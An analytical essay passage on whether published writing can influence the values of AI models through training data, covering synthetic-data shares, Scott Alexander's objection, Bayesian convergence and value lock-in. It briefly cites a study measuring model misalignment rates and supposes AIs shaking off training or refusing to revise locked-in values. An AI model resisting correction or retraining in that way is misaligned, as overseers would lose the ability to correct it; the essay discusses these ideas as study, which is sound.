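Machine-written text now makes up a large part of some training corpora, even without counting machine-written web pages. About 10 trillion (roughly 45%) of the 22 trillion tokens in the training data for the smaller K2-Horizon models are synthetic. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. Sirovatka and colleagues don't say how much of the synthetic text went into that mix, but if all of it did, it made up about 40%.

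*It's All Training* (2026), from a team led by the French company Pleias, describes an extreme case of this. The team trained small models only on synthetic text, about 80 billion tokens generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Software wrote 100 questions for each passage, and another model answered them based on the passage. The 600-million-parameter version came within 5 percentage points of a similar-sized model from Alibaba on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, despite training on a small fraction as much text. It did considerably worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. The only human authors with direct influence here are Wikipedia's editors, and the developer chooses which of their articles to use. The nurse could influence such a model by improving the article on end-of-life care, if the developer picked it, but Wikipedia's rules would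 keep out her personal experience.

A large share of synthetic text doesn't dilute human writing equally on every subject. Much of the new text in K2-Horizon's corpus is worked mathematics and programming, which barely competes with an essay on dying patients. Texts about planning, law and everyday reasoning compete with it more.

There is also evidence that developers will keep wanting human text. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixes of training data. In trial models with 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with the most instruction-style data had the best average score, 40.5, and the one with the most web text had the worst, 36.6. The team then used many small runs to predict scores for a model about twenty times larger. They chose the web-heavy mix, which had a predicted score of 57.4, compared with 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mix. The prediction is for a model far larger than those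 in the runs it is based on, and the "web" category includes machine rewrites of web pages. Still, the result suggests that broad, varied text becomes more valuable as models grow.

Reinforcement learning can weaken a text's effect on a model without adding competing text. The largest K2-Horizon model spent 13.3 days in post-training, including 4.7 on reinforcement learning. The rewards covered search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance where appropriate. Developers publish too few such figures to show how the share has changed from year to year, but Kutasov and colleagues write that the range of tasks for training capabilities is growing rapidly. They warn that the usual safety conversations may no longer shape behaviour as widely as they did. If so, more of a model's conduct will depend on habits it learned from rewards, and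 perhaps on its corpus where neither rewards nor conversations guided it.

### Scott Alexander's dilemma

Developers can also decide a question outright, and this is where Scott Alexander's case against influencing AI by argument begins. His point that an essay for atheism would barely shift an average of the whole corpus is only one part of a longer argument on Astral Codex Ten, which has four steps:

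1. Companies won't leave a subject as sensitive as religion to the corpus. They will train their models to be neutral. Even if they don't, whatever values they do train in will drag religious opinions along, as training for helpfulness seems to drag models towards Buddhism.
2. If neither happens, perhaps because an AI has shaken off its training, then it must form its opinion either by averaging what its corpus says or by thinking about the question.
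3. If it averages, the essay is lost.
4. If it thinks, a superintelligence will think far beyond anything the essay could add.

Writing could then matter only in a sweet spot between the two, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce one.

The first step is convincing for religion but much less so for subjects that no developer has thought about. His remark about Buddhism also partly weakens his argument. Training for helpfulness can pull a model towards Buddhism only if the model already connects the two, and it would have learned that connection from human writing. When developers choose one value directly, the training text may determine which other values the model picks up with it.

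Language models don't form opinions the way the third step describes, because an essay competes for influence mainly with other text on the same subject. The conclusion still holds for much-discussed questions like the existence of God.

### Between averaging and reasoning

The fourth step is the strongest, and it depends on reasoning being able to correct whatever a model started with. For factual questions it usually can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AIs leave training with opposite views on whether most dying patients want to know their prognosis. One gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour and the other 4 to 1 against. Both then study ten independent surveys, each with a result that is three times as likely if most patients want to know as if most don't. By Bayes' rule, each survey multiplies the odds by 3, so ten surveys multiply them by about 59,000. The first AI ends at about 236,000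 to 1 in favour and the second at about 15,000 to 1. Both are practically certain, and the difference between their training data no longer matters.

Suppose the question is whether a patient's right to know outweighs a family's wish to protect him. Any survey result is equally likely whichever answer is right, so surveys don't change the odds of either answer. Two AIs that start out disagreeing could study every survey ever made and still disagree.

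Moral reasoning involves more than collecting data. An AI can also look for contradictions among its principles or work out what they imply in unusual cases. If there are moral truths that any careful reasoner would find, the two AIs should end up agreeing, and the nurse's influence would last only until they did. A reflective AI might also notice that its leaning comes from what people happened to publish, and set it aside. But it would still need some standard for choosing a replacement, and it learned its standards from the same text. Helping to set the standards by which a superintelligence judges arguments looks like the best candidate for Alexander's sweet spot, because the essay could then matter without having to win an argument with the superintelligence.

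There is slight evidence from current models that examples of good behavior influence a model more when they include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on transcripts in which the assistant refused to misbehave in situations much like their tests. This reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. A superintelligence might treat such lessons quite differently.

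Alexander himself allows for one middle case. He imagines an AI whose ethics resemble utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce. The AI is undecided about how far to accept the "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a much smaller population of very happy people. If it found no fact to settle the matter, it might ask people what they think. Alexander expects a short list of opinions to cover such cases.

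Questions about weight may be more common than he suggests, because almost every choice between two goods includes one, such as how much false hope a peaceful last month is worth, or how much a hen's pain counts beside a cheaper meal. A list of opinions also works only for questions that somebody has already asked. Few people would have put the treatment of hens on such a list two hundred years ago, and writers had to raise the subject before anyone could vote on it.

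Text that developers select, such as a constitution, isn't lost in the average of the training data, and it shapes the model before the model can reason well enough to question it. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a page that a developer uses as a source for thousands of synthetic ones. But in these cases most of the power belongs to whoever selects the text.

### An estimate with invented numbers

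Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions for lasting influence lets us compare different kinds of writing. Suppose 1,000 people each publish twenty essays on one theme, all as long as the nurse's, for about 54 million tokens in total. The percentages below are assumed chances that each condition holds to a noticeable degree, given that the earlier ones did.

| Condition | Portrayals of AI | Arguments for a neglected moral cause | Ordinary opinion |
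|---|---|---|---|
| The text enters the corpus | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| It changes dispositions | 20% | 30% | 2% |
| The change survives post-training | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| It survives into later generations | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| It survives an AI's own reasoning | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| First four conditions together | 2.7% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| All five together | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.04% |

Portrayals of AI get 20% for changing dispositions because such text clearly can do so in concentrated doses, but these essays would be scattered among more than a trillion tokens about AI. They get only 30% for surviving post-training because developers work hardest on how an assistant sees itself. Writing about a neglected cause competes with fewer pages, and developers are less likely to target the subject in post-training. It also gets the highest figure for the last condition because a capable AI could examine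 an argument and accept it, whereas a story about how AIs behave becomes less persuasive once the AI can observe itself. Ordinary opinion fails mainly because many other people have already written the same thing.

Most of the gap between a neglected cause and ordinary opinion comes from the second condition, where the two figures differ by a factor of 15. On every other condition they differ by at most a factor of 3. So for a writer choosing a subject, how crowded it is matters most.

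The overall estimate depends mainly on the last condition, because reasonable people could disagree widely about its probability. Someone who expects a superintelligence to work out its ethics from nothing might say 2%, and someone who thinks it can only reason from what it was given might say 70%. For the neglected cause, going from 2% to 70% raises the estimate from 0.2% to 5.7%, while raising the probability of survival through post-training from 20% to 70% raises it only from 1.0% to 3.4%.

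Multiplying a chain of guesses tends to give low estimates, partly because people forget other routes to the same result. For example, an essay that persuades someone who helps write a developer's constitution skips the first three conditions. The calculation can also overstate the value of writing. If a cause is right and a superintelligence would have recognised that without help, a text supporting it makes no lasting difference, even if the text survives.

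### Lock-in and the closing window

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason why the last condition could preserve influence rather than end it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that a single set of values could become locked in and persist for an extremely long time. Advanced AI could make this possible, because software can be copied with its goals intact and doesn't age. He compares the present to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the technical case that institutions run by AI could pursue a detailed set of values for millions of years or more. Forethought, a research group where MacAskill works, has published it alongside later work on the same theme.

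On this view, an AI that can revise its values may have good reason not to, because an agent that cares about something will usually expect less of it to happen if it stops caring. The last condition would then be close to certain for whatever values the AI had at lock-in. Those values would most likely come from a developer or a government, so lock-in raises the stakes without giving an outside writer a larger share of the influence. A longtermist, who gives great weight to the distant future, might still think that a tiny chance of shifting something permanent is worth an afternoon of writing. But the shift could be for the worse. If the nurse is wrong about what dying patients need, it would be much better for her influence to fade. MacAskill wants to avoid early lock-in and keep many moral views alive, which favours writing that explains a disagreement over writing that tries to end it.

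If values are going to become fixed, writers need to know how long they have to influence them. Gwern suggests in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* that they may have little time left. People may have nothing to offer future models except plain observations that nobody has recorded and researchers' most specialised findings, in which case they should write for other reasons. He still expects developers to want the best human writing as a foundation for their synthetic text. Goedecke has responded to similar pressures by writing more, because he wants his work in the training data as early as possible.

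The delay between writing and training shortens the time further. Motif 3's developers collected text up to March 2026 and published their report in August. Olmo 3 was released most of a year after its last web snapshot. An essay therefore has to be online at least several months before the release of the model it is meant to shape. Developers can use text that is already in the archives in every corpus they build from now on, while an essay from 2028 might have only one or two chances to be included before a transition, if the transition comes soon.

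The objection that time is running out to influence AI through writing is strongest for raw text that nobody selects. Developers who generate trillions of synthetic tokens still need human pages to generate them from, and the K2-Horizon results suggest that larger models gain more from variety. A page used as a source may have more influence than any single page had when developers trained on the crawl. The nurse would gain more from writing one of the eight documents that a search returns for a question about dying patients than from publishing ten more essays that no search returns.
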